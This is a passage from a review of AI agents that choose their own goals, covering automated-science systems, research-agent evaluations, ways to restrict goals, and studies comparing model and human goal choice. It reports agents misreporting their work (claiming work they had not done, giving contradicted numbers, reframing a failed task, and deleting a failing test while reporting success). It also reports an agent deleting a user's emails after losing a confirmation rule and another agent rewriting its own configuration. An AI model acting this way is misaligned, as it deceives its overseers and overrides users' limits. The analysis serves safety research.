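A second version writes its code from scratch. It builds a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and tests how much each component contributes. At each stage the system tries many variants of the code, and a language model picks the best one to continue from. The designers set when each stage ends. The first ends when a prototype runs, the second when results have settled and the code works on at least two datasets, and the last two when the computing budget runs out. The system then writes a paper, and an "Automated Reviewer" combines five AI reviews into a verdict.

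With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, at a leading machine learning conference. They gave the system the workshop's theme and did not edit the papers. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. Two of the papers fell short of the average acceptance threshold. The third, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any accepted paper.

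The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the researchers themselves judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, so one in three is not the system's success rate. They checked that the idea fitted the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and the formatting was right. Without this selection, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others.

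The Automated Reviewer's verdicts need similar care. On papers from after its training data ended, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But the Automated Reviewer more often accepted weak papers, while the human reviewers more often rejected good ones. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For the human reviewers, these figures were 17% and 52%. If a system wrote 100 papers and 10 were good enough, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 47 weak papers and 8 good ones at these rates, and the human reviewers about 15 weak papers and 5 good ones. A system that relied on the Automated Reviewer would miss few good papers, but someone would still have to find them among the weak ones.

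### Kosmos starts from a scientist's objective

*Kosmos* has less freedom to choose its question, because the scientists who use it supply a dataset and an objective, such as explaining why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that it then works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and running about 42,000 lines of code. In each cycle, it runs up to ten analyses and literature searches, adds summaries to a shared record, and uses that record to choose what to investigate next. It writes its reports once it judges that it has met the objective.

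In the mouse study, Kosmos worked out on its own which brain chemicals to focus on. It proposed that cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy, which the researchers who collected the data had also concluded but not yet published. Kosmos then tried to rule out the alternative that the brain was making more of these building blocks from scratch. This was a sensible question, but the data could not settle it because they showed how much of each chemical was present, not how fast it was forming.

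Experts checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for claims from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the results. These percentages are consistent with 11 correct interpretations out of 19, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about a third and four fifths.

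Mitchener and colleagues suggest that the system tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they did not measure whether it chose the most informative analyses. They also note that the wording of the objective affects which direction the system takes, so whoever writes the objective has more influence over the research than it might seem. Experts still have to work out which findings matter.

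### What agents do with a good question

A system might produce weak research because it asks poor questions or because it can't answer good ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by giving agents questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of model has been working with. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

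The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments, fixing crashed machines and producing complete papers. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The problems began when the first ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on detection tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. The reviewing tools flagged many of the weaknesses that human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

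When an agent is asked for a detector and instead claims that detectors don't work, the switch resembles hindsight relabelling. A robot arm can try for the original target again, but an agent that relabels at the end of a research project has answered a different question from the one it was given.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. They acknowledge that they studied only two papers, that the graders knew an AI system had written the results, and that some of the team are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed.

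The problem persists in newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own work and set the conditions for success. Nine agents each attempted 15 projects, with no time limit and with access to all the conditions. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The agents also tended to reduce the scope of the project without being asked.

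GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, passing on 11 of 15 papers. It also graded all the papers, so its lead may partly reflect a bias toward its own work. Such a bias less easily explains why none of the 135 papers counted as valid, but to do so a paper had to satisfy every item on a detailed list.

### What agents ask when they can choose

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) has an agent choose its own research question, and reports every run in the evaluation to prevent selective reporting. A person describes the research area in one or two sentences. The agent then writes at least 12 candidate questions and checks each for common faults, such as an answer that follows from the definitions. It scores the candidates, has another model criticise the top five, and chooses one by the total of its own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

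All five runs produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level. The 13 earlier development runs show more about how an agent chooses. In the first, which specified no area or procedure, the agent thought of two questions, picked a variation on a classic probability problem and finished within 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In a later run on computer science, seven of the agent's 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The instructions for that run had limited these same resources, so the agent seems to have drawn its topics from its own working conditions.

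In the next run, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science, suggested studying societal problems and told the agent not to base topics on its resource limits. Of the 15 candidates, 14 concerned matters such as water, energy and health. Fujimura changed several instructions at once, so the runs can't show which change had this effect. But they suggest that a few words from a person can largely determine what an agent asks, even when the agent writes and selects the question itself.

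A much larger experiment took place on the research platform alphaXiv between August and November 2026. According to Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, the 35 participating laboratories chose the models, topics and budgets, and the agents came up with the hypotheses and ran computational experiments. The agents produced 936 papers and started a journal with AI editors and reviewers. The Russian report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) notes that they often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

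That report also includes a blind comparison in which two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable papers by people.

| Average score out of 10 | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' large lead on rigour is doubtful. Kiến Thức reports that running the code to check serious criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These papers had already attracted criticism, so the rate for all 936 may be much lower. The novelty scores also come from AI judges, and the difference is small. That difference is consistent with the organisers' observation about familiar topics, but experiments comparing the goals people and models choose would test this more directly.

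### Who makes which choice

The systems differ most in who chooses the question.

| System | Field | Question | Method | Test of success | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | System | System | System | System, for each task | People |
| The AI Scientist | People | System | System | AI reviewer, using conference guidelines | People's rules and budget |
| Kosmos | People | People set the objective, the system its hypotheses | System | System judges the objective, people the value of the findings | System, within a limit |
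| Agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues | People | People | System | People | System, within a limit |
| Agents tested by Lee and colleagues | People | People | System, within set bounds | People | System |
| The system built by Fujimura | People, in a sentence or two | System | System | AI reviewer, using written instructions | System, within a limit |

People chose the field for every system except Automated Capability Discovery, which can propose any task that reveals something about the subject model. It is also the only system that writes a new test of success for each goal, and the sentence about the dog shows how this can go wrong. In the other studies, people wrote the standards, although an AI reviewer sometimes applies them.

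Origo's *Már a laborban is terjeszkedik az MI* (2026) describes a laboratory system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden whose developers told it to study baker's yeast. People set the research priorities, and the system poses biological questions, plans experiments to answer them and updates its knowledge with the results.

None of these systems is fully autotelic by the definition in Colas and colleagues' survey. Several generate goals, but none trains on the results to get better at reaching them.

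AI companies also say that people choose the direction of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The September post announces that OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. In the six months before the post, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

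OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence about who decides, because a decision can be stated in a few words. An agent could write ten thousand lines of code and one sentence recommending the next experiment, and the sentence might matter more. The explicit statement about priorities is better evidence, although the company is describing its own work.

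By October the agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention, up from 13% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They did best at monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, but still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments.

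## Restricting and shaping what goals an agent can set

Fujimura's development runs suggest that a person can influence an agent's goals with a few words of instruction. People can also restrict which goals the agent can represent, which it proposes or selects, what it counts as success, and which actions it may take. Restrictions early in the loop leave fewer bad goals for later steps to deal with, but they usually exclude more good ones too.

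### Limiting what the agent can represent

An agent can only set goals that its goal space contains. Sigaud and colleagues describe two systems, DECSTR and GANGSTR, that move simulated blocks and express every goal as spatial relations between them, such as the red block being close to the blue one. GANGSTR has five blocks and can aim for stacks, pyramids and combinations of these. No combination of its relations describes a broken block, so GANGSTR can't set out to break one, and nobody had to foresee that goal and forbid it.

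However, this restricts only the outcomes an agent can aim for, and the agent can still choose how to reach them. There are infinitely many ways to bring the red block close to the blue one, and DECSTR learns to find the easiest in the current scene. If a glass stood between the blocks, the easiest way might be to push the glass off the table, and this wouldn't affect the agent's score because its relations don't include glasses.

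The method also helps little when an agent's goals are sentences from a language model, because such sentences can describe almost anything. Designers can impose a fixed format, as Absolute Zero does with its three types of task, but they lose much of the variety that made language attractive.

### Shaping what it proposes

When the goal space is too large to restrict, designers can still influence which goals the agent tends to propose, as the human-written examples in LMA3's prompt did. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, suggest deriving goals from a statement of what people want. They worry that a robot guided only by intrinsic motivation will learn many things its users don't need, and that it might explore by searching someone's bag, breaking fragile objects or entering a forbidden room.

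Their framework has three levels:

- A purpose is what a designer or user wants, in terms that don't depend on a particular place. An example is having fruit sorted into different containers.
- A desire is the robot's internal representation of an objective. A desire that the designer builds in is a need, such as keeping the battery charged. One that the robot learns, usually from a user's purpose, is a mission.
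- A state-goal is a situation that satisfies the desire in one particular environment. In one kitchen it might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

To make this precise, they describe situations as points in a space *P* whose dimensions matter for the purpose, such as the number of apples in a basket and the basket's distance from the table. A utility function *u* gives each point a value. The purpose is then the set of points with a value other than zero,

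P^U = {p ∈ P : u(p) ≠ 0}.

The robot has its own space for representing the mission. An alignment function *f* matches each point *m* in that space to a point in the user's space, and *m* is given the same utility as that point, so u(m) = u(f(m)). In each environment, the robot's goal is the set of observations that correspond to points in its mission. The robot can therefore work out new goals in a kitchen that its user has never seen.

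*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) proposes a robot that converts a spoken purpose to text, identifies the objects in front of it and asks a language model which of them are relevant to that purpose. The robot then favours those objects when it explores.

The framework fails if *f* matches the wrong things. The user and the robot can interpret a sentence like "fruit sorted into different containers" differently, for example if only one of them counts tomatoes as fruit. Relevant objects can also be dangerous. If the purpose is to prepare fruit, a knife is highly relevant, so the robot would practise with it more.

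Another approach is to let the agent propose any goal and then filter its proposals. OMNI-EPIC already uses a language model to reject dull tasks, and a similar filter could reject harmful ones. But an agent that runs for a long time makes many proposals. Suppose that 1% of them are harmful and the filter catches 99% of those. The chance that at least one harmful proposal gets through is about 10% over 1,000 proposals and 63% over 10,000. The real risk could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the filter works as well on unfamiliar proposals as on familiar ones.

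### Influencing which goals it selects

Children can learn through direct instruction, free play, or guided play, in which an adult helps without taking over. Sigaud and colleagues want machines to learn through guided play, with a teacher influencing how the machines represent their goals or how often they pick each one.

GANGSTR learns with a teaching procedure called Help Me Explore. The agent keeps a map of the block arrangements it has discovered, and the tutor has a copy of this map and a complete one.

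1. The tutor suggests an arrangement at the edge of the agent's map.
2. If the agent succeeds, the tutor suggests one just beyond the edge, which the agent can reach by moving a single block.
3. The agent remembers the pair and can practise it later without the tutor.

In the remaining episodes, the agent picks at random from the arrangements it has discovered on its own. When researchers varied the share of episodes with a tutor from 0% to 100%, a moderate share worked best.

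This supports guided play as a way to learn, but the experiment did not test whether a tutor can keep an agent from pursuing bad goals. The agent immediately pursues any goal the tutor suggests, including a bad one, and returns to choosing its own whenever the tutor is absent. Sigaud and colleagues say that a more realistic agent would need some way to decide between its own goals and the tutor's. That would protect it from bad tutors but could also lead it to ignore good ones.

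Selection can also follow a score. GenericAgent, a language-model agent from 2026 that operates a user's own computer, can look for things to do when it is idle. It rates each candidate task from 1 to 10 on four criteria and combines the ratings:

S = 0.3·B + 0.2·D + 0.3·U + 0.2·I.

*B* is high for kinds of skill the agent has few of, *D* for skills it often uses, *U* for practical value and *I* for novelty. Suppose scanning the home network for unknown devices gets *B* = 9, *D* = 1, *U* = 6 and *I* = 8, while improving a popular backup script gets *B* = 2, *D* = 9, *U* = 8 and *I* = 2. The agent would prefer the scan, because its overall score is 6.3 and the script's is 5.2.

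The formula has no term for possible harm, and it favours unfamiliar activities, whose risks the user is less likely to have considered. Adding such a term would help, but the score only ranks the available candidates, so if all of them are bad, the agent still gets a bad goal.

### Changing what counts as success

The scoring rule can also include what Baldassarre and colleagues call "avoidance purposes", which have negative utility. They illustrate these with an imagined robot whose user wants it to visit people during the day and sets a utility of 1 for doing so. The robot also visits people at night, when they are asleep, because nothing discourages it. The user therefore adds a utility of up to 1 for recharging at night, hoping the battery will be full by day, and a utility of -10 for visiting anyone at night.

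| What the robot does | Utility with the first purpose | Utility with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a person by day | 1 | 1 |
| Recharges by day | 0 | 0 |
| Visits a person at night | 0 | −10 |
| Visits a person and recharges at night | 0 | −9 |

(The table leaves out the rewards the robot gets from its built-in needs for company and energy.) The user discovered the gap in the first purpose only by watching the robot exploit it. Recharging by day still carries no penalty, so the user may need a fourth purpose. Correcting a robot after each mistake is acceptable when the mistake wakes someone up, but less so when it injures them.

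Baldassarre and colleagues deliberately kept the robot's behaviour the same before and after the change to show how the numbers differ. The case illustrates the scoring but isn't evidence that a robot would learn to comply.

A penalty of 10 also doesn't rule out waking people. If waking one person at night let the robot make 11 additional daytime visits, it would still gain overall. Baldassarre and colleagues offer a stricter alternative, in which the robot must fully satisfy certain desires, such as not hurting people, before any others can affect its behaviour.

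Their formal definition of a purpose includes every point whose utility is not zero, so it includes the visits with a utility of −10. A program that gave a reward of 1 for reaching any of these points would teach the robot to wake people up. The imagined robot avoids this by storing a state as a goal only if its utility is above zero.

### Restricting actions during an overnight session

Restricting actions leaves an agent free to set any goal, but prevents it from carrying out some of its plans. GenericAgent's developers describe a session that began when the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent had no assigned task. It could inspect the computer, write reports, create tools and do reversible local maintenance. The rules barred it from publishing anything, making payments or making destructive changes to the system.

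Over at least 15 rounds, the agent checked the computer's network connections and found a stock-trading program using 939 ports at 3 a.m. It listed the programs that start automatically and wrote scripts to monitor ports and processes. It read technology websites and summarised what was popular. It also checked 294 installed Python packages, found two known vulnerabilities in one of them, and corrected inconsistent file extensions in its own records.

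Nobody asked for these particular tasks, although the agent's built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement steered it toward this kind of work. The session shows that an agent can find plausible work within such limits. The session is much weaker evidence that the limits work, because the developers chose it as a demonstration from more than 500 sessions and describe no attempt to do anything forbidden.

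The permitted actions also carry risks. Inspecting a computer can expose private files, and a website can contain text meant to give the agent instructions. A script that is harmless when the agent writes it can cause damage if someone later runs it with broader permissions.

Limits also have to stay in place while the agent runs. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a reported incident involving OpenClaw, another agent that can act on a user's behalf. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. When its context filled up, compaction removed that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. In another reported case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour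 for two weeks.

In both cases, the agent's own operation could remove or change the text meant to guide it. A separate program that blocked deletion commands would have kept working after compaction.

### The case against fixed lists

All these methods are easier to use when people know in advance what they want to prevent. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that knowing this is a particular problem for open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of working towards one specified result. People value open-ended search because it produces results they didn't foresee, and they can't write a list of forbidden goals that covers results they didn't foresee.

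Ecoffet and colleagues explain why the results are hard to control by distinguishing the ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, including that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards, and the agent incentives are what the agents pursue. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive usually translates the objective directly, such as by rewarding a classifier for accuracy, but in open-ended search it is a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. The agents' incentives can also differ from the explicit ones. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control.

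They also suggest that such departures can be desirable. Much of what people value, including justice and creativity, comes from pursuing ends other than reproduction, which is a reason not to tie every agent rigidly to the incentives that produced it. But people judge their own departure by human values, and a different kind of agent could depart in ways they would hate.

Sheth and colleagues make the argument about novelty more formal, using an existing definition of open-endedness. Let M_t be an observer's model of a system after seeing its outputs up to time *t*, and let L(M_t, A) be the error when that model predicts a later output *A*. The system is novel if, for every future output A_j, there is a still later output A_k such that

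E[L(M_t, A_k)] > E[L(M_t, A_j)],

where E is the expected value. In other words, an observer who stops learning at time *t* will always find some later outputs even harder to predict. A fixed list of forbidden goals is in the same position, since it contains only what its writers could imagine when they wrote it.

The definition also requires an open-ended system to be learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of its outputs predicts later ones better. A reviewer who keeps watching should therefore do better than a fixed list, though some outputs may still be surprising. Unpredictable outputs also need not be harmful, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment. Their formal argument gives good reason to expect gaps in any fixed list, but it doesn't show how often those gaps will matter.

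### Restricting effects instead of ideas

One reply is to restrict what an open-ended system can do to the world without restricting its ideas. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, and suggests that existing methods for making exploration safer might carry over. Safe exploration is meant to keep an agent out of dangerous situations while it learns. Impact regularisation penalises large changes to the environment. Neither requires a list of every bad goal, but penalising large changes can also discourage large improvements.

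People can also review results before the system builds on them. If a system like OMNI-EPIC bases new tasks on an archive, removing a bad task also prevents the tasks that would have come from it. Review comes too late if the first attempt has already caused damage, so it works best when the agent runs in a sandbox isolated from anything important. Because people can't check every result, Sheth and colleagues suggest that automatic monitors could screen them all and pass suspicious ones to more capable or expensive reviewers.

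Some of their other suggestions restrict novelty directly, such as keeping a system close to behaviours known to be safe or limiting how much more complex each new result may be. Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. "Necessarily" is too strong, because giving an agent a disposable copy of a user's files makes mistakes less harmful without excluding any ideas, and takes little time. The trade-off is harder to avoid when an idea has to be tried in the real world, as with a new drug.

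Critics might object that such restrictions will either fail or remove the benefits of open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues respond that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that studying risks early can prevent harsher rules later. They also accept more exploration with weaker guarantees in low-stakes areas such as art and games, so in practice they disagree with these critics less than their paper's title suggests.

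It is also hard to resolve without measurements, which neither they nor Ecoffet and colleagues provide. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test called selective discovery. A search algorithm would receive lists of desirable and undesirable kinds of result, and have to find good examples of the first without ever finding good examples of the second. In a simpler version, it would discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. Comparing the number of behaviours found with and without this condition would show how much the restriction reduces novelty. But both versions specify the danger in advance, so they can't measure protection against dangers that nobody has thought of.

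### A coding agent improves its workspace

Suppose someone tells a coding agent to improve its workspace, a folder containing programs, notes and experimental results. Its owner considers three restrictions:

- A narrow goal list allows it to fix failing tests, update documentation and remove unused files.
- A proposal filter uses a language model to read a one-sentence description of each goal and reject anything that seems harmful or irrelevant.
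- An action limit confines the agent to a copy of the folder that preserves every earlier version, and gives it no internet access.

| What the agent would do | Narrow goal list | Proposal filter | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a tool that finds duplicated code | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Delete "unused" files, including the only copy of some results | Allows it | Probably allows it | Makes it reversible |
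| Post an error log with customer names on a public forum | Blocks it | Blocks it if the proposal mentions the names | Blocks it |
| Copy a password into the documentation | Allows it | Blocks it if the proposal mentions the password | Allows it |
| "Fix" a failing test by deleting it | Allows it | Allows it if the proposal only says "fix the test" | Makes it reversible |

The narrow list excludes the new tool, which could be the agent's most useful idea, but still lets the agent delete the results because removing unused files is an approved goal. The filter could allow the tool, but it checks a short description that may omit the harmful part. The action limit protects the results and the customers without anyone having to predict either mistake. It doesn't stop the agent from copying the password, which could leak if the owner later shares the documentation.

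Combining the filter with the action limit would keep the new tool and reduce most of the other risks. The owner could restore the deleted test but might not notice it was missing, because every remaining test passes and the agent reports success. To catch the deletion, the owner has to change what counts as success, for example by running the original tests from a copy that the agent can't edit.

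## How language models choose goals compared with people

How much an agent's goals need restricting depends partly on which goals it would choose on its own. Systems like OMNI depend on a language model choosing roughly as a person would. One way to check this is to have people and models choose from the same set of goals and compare their choices.

### Six potions

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, had 175 students play an online game as apprentice alchemists. Four of the game's six potions need two ingredients, and the other two need four. Players must add the ingredients in the right order, which they find by trial and error. After each attempt, the flask either fills or stays empty.

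Players first had to attempt each potion twice. They then chose which potion to attempt in each of 144 trials. Finally, a surprise test required them to make each potion four times without feedback. Learning the recipes earned them no extra money or course credit.

Ordinary learning progress, the change in competence over recent practice, is not much use in this game. A potion that needs two of four available ingredients has 12 possible sequences. A player who has tried nine of them without success has made no measurable progress, because every attempt has failed. But only three sequences are left, and the player can work that out. Molinaro and colleagues call this latent learning progress, and compare it to trying the combinations of a lock. They calculate it as

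LLP = 1 − (sequences tried) / (sequences possible)

until the player finds the recipe, when it drops to 0. After nine failures it is 0.25. (Despite the name, the number measures how much is left to search, so it falls as the player gets closer.)

To find out which signals people followed, they fitted several models of choice to each player's decisions. In all of them, the probability of choosing potion *g* is

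P(g) = exp(Σ β_f · V_f(g)) / Σ_h exp(Σ β_f · V_f(h)),

where V_f(g) is a running estimate of how potion *g* rates on factor *f*, β_f is the weight that the player gives to this factor, and *h* runs over all six potions. Every model included the player's recent success with the potion. One had no other factor. The others added ordinary progress, latent progress, whether the recipe was related to those of other potions, or the last two together.

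The model with recent success and latent progress best described roughly 63% of players, and the model that also included related recipes best described another 22%. The model with recent success and ordinary progress best described only 12%. The average weights on success and latent progress were both negative, so people tended to choose potions they were still failing to make but were close to solving.

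The game suits latent progress unusually well, though, because one success solves a potion for good and every new failure rules out a sequence. Someone practising a tennis serve has no list of remaining possibilities, and can miss a serve today after getting it right yesterday. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is specific to this task.

Players also differed a lot. The largest group, 75 people, learned most of the recipes and got 86% right on the test. Another 39 switched potions often and got 27%. The remaining group of eight kept making the few potions they had already solved. They were right 67% of the time when they could choose, but 46% on the test.

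### The same game with five models

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models. Other researchers had trained one of these models, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate people. The prompt contained the rules, the list of potions and the results of all earlier trials, so a model could learn from those results even though its weights did not change. The table gives averages.

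| Player | Correct in free trials | Correct on the test | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the last potion | Evenness of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |

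(Evenness is the entropy of the choices. It is 1.79 for a player who chooses all six potions equally often and 0 for one who always chooses the same potion.)

GPT-5 and Qwen did better than people in the free trials but much worse on the test. In the median GPT-5 run, nearly all the free attempts were at the same potion, and nearly all succeeded. GPT-5's median test score was 17%, which is what a player would score by knowing one recipe and failing at the other five. This is an extreme version of what the eight students did.

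Four of the six potions need only two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick one of these 67% of the time. Compared with random choice, people leaned slightly towards the harder potions, while GPT-5 and Qwen leaned strongly towards the easier ones.

Claude's 62% is similar to the human figure but probably has a different cause. In all 50 runs, Claude chose the first potion on the list most often, and it rarely switched, so the order of the list seems to have determined whether it practised an easy potion or a hard one. It also usually failed to find the recipe.

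Gemini was the main exception. It picked easy potions and repeated its last choice about as often as people did, and it sometimes went through all six potions in turn, as some people did after solving them. But its test scores varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points compared with 32.

According to the paper's abstract, different runs of the same model varied little. This is true of the test scores for all five models, but less true of their choices. The rate of repeating a potion varied slightly more among Gemini's runs than among people.

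People also often searched for recipes by trying ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, which saves having to remember every failed sequence. They did this 13 times on average, while no model averaged more than four. The models' ability to reread the whole record does not seem to explain this difference, because they searched in order even less, or no differently, when Molinaro, August and colleagues cut the record to as few as 12 trials.

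### Reasoning, personas and new wording

The researchers then tried to make the models behave more like people. GPT-5 had used minimal reasoning in the main experiment, so they asked it, Gemini and Qwen to reason step by step in up to 100 words before each choice. All three got more recipes right in the free trials. Qwen's repetition fell from 94% to 69%, and its test score doubled to 38%. GPT-5 got 99% right in the free trials but repeated itself even more and scored only 32% on the test. Gemini's repetition fell to 30%, well below the human rate.

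Telling GPT-5 and Qwen that they were students taking part in a study for course credit barely changed their behavior. Gemini started going through all the potions in turn about ten times per run, compared with twice for people.

Two other versions replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words such as "dax". Claude's success rate in the free trials rose from 7% to 45% with the acrobatic moves but only to 17% with the nonsense words. Otherwise, the wording made little difference to what the models chose.

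### Different goals or a different reading of the task?

The paper describes the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as "reward hacking" because they exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label seems too harsh, given the prompt. It introduces "an alchemy game where you create potions" and asks which potion the model would like to create, with no instruction to learn all the recipes and no mention of a test. If the aim is to fill flasks, making the same potion 144 times is a perfect strategy.

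People didn't know about the test either. But they played as apprentices, a role that suggests learning and is missing from the text version. Most people would also find it dull to make one potion 144 times.

None of the variants asked the models to learn as many recipes as possible, which would be a simple control. In the earlier experiment with monsters and their favourite foods, telling people to learn and to expect a test greatly changed which family they practised with. If the same instruction made GPT-5 practise all six potions, its repetition would reflect how it interprets a vague request more than what it prefers.

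Two further experiments partly answer this objection. In one, GPT-5.4 played through a website like the one people had used, with the same instructions, and still differed from people on nearly every measure. It chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time and repeated its last choice 84% of the time, but got only 27% of its free attempts right. It often repeated the same wrong recipe, which GPT-5 had not done. Molinaro, August and colleagues point out that trouble seeing the page could cause such differences.

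The other experiment used a fishing game that Holton and colleagues designed to study how long people stick with a goal. Players fill nets with crab, octopus or fish. A net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches loses the catch so far. But the offers change, so switching is sometimes worth it. Here the prompt did state the aim, which was to score as many points as possible.

People held on to their catch for too long. Gemini and Qwen did so to a similar degree, GPT-5 held on even longer, and Centaur gave up too soon. Claude switched in only ten of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. So an unclear aim doesn't explain all the differences between the models and people, although this game tests when a player abandons a goal more than which goals it prefers. The human data were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

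Newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in these experiments. Gemini's results show that a language model can choose in a fairly human way, so the results for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to their successors. But GPT-5.4 shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily choose more like people do.

The game offers six goals and players can't add their own, so it measures how they choose goals, not how they invent them.

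### Making up a game

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, studied how people invent games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. Each person had to make up a single-player game with scoring rules. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into programs that take a record of what a player did and return a score. Each program is therefore a complete goal. Some programs, such as the one with the rule about staying on the rug, need the whole trajectory to compute the score.

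When Davidson and colleagues broke the programs into abstract building blocks, they found 126 kinds. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People seem to invent goals mostly by recombining familiar parts, with an occasional unusual one. They also know which combinations make sense. Participants proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. IMAGINE's word-swapping rule did not check whether combinations made sense, so it could produce "open the parsley".

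The researchers then built a generator that has this kind of knowledge without using a language model. It learns to distinguish the human games from randomly damaged copies, using 89 features of the programs, some of which estimate whether an action is physically feasible. It then mutates and recombines programs, and keeps the best one of each type. Its games got substantially worse when the researchers removed the features for physical common sense, the features for coherence, or the recombination step.

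In the preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), a hundred people rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games scored about as well as human ones if a participant had also invented a game of the same type. Some generated games were of entirely new types, such as one that combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no apparent reason. These scored 1.4 points lower on a five-point scale of human-likeness and 1.0 lower on how fun they would be to play.

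Davidson and colleagues call the games of familiar types "indistinguishable" from human ones, which somewhat overstates the evidence. Raters often disagreed with one another, and the difference in human-likeness was 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.27, so a true gap of half a point is quite possible. The generator's games were also most convincing when they belonged to types people had already created. Games that it scored as better examples tended to get lower ratings for creativity.

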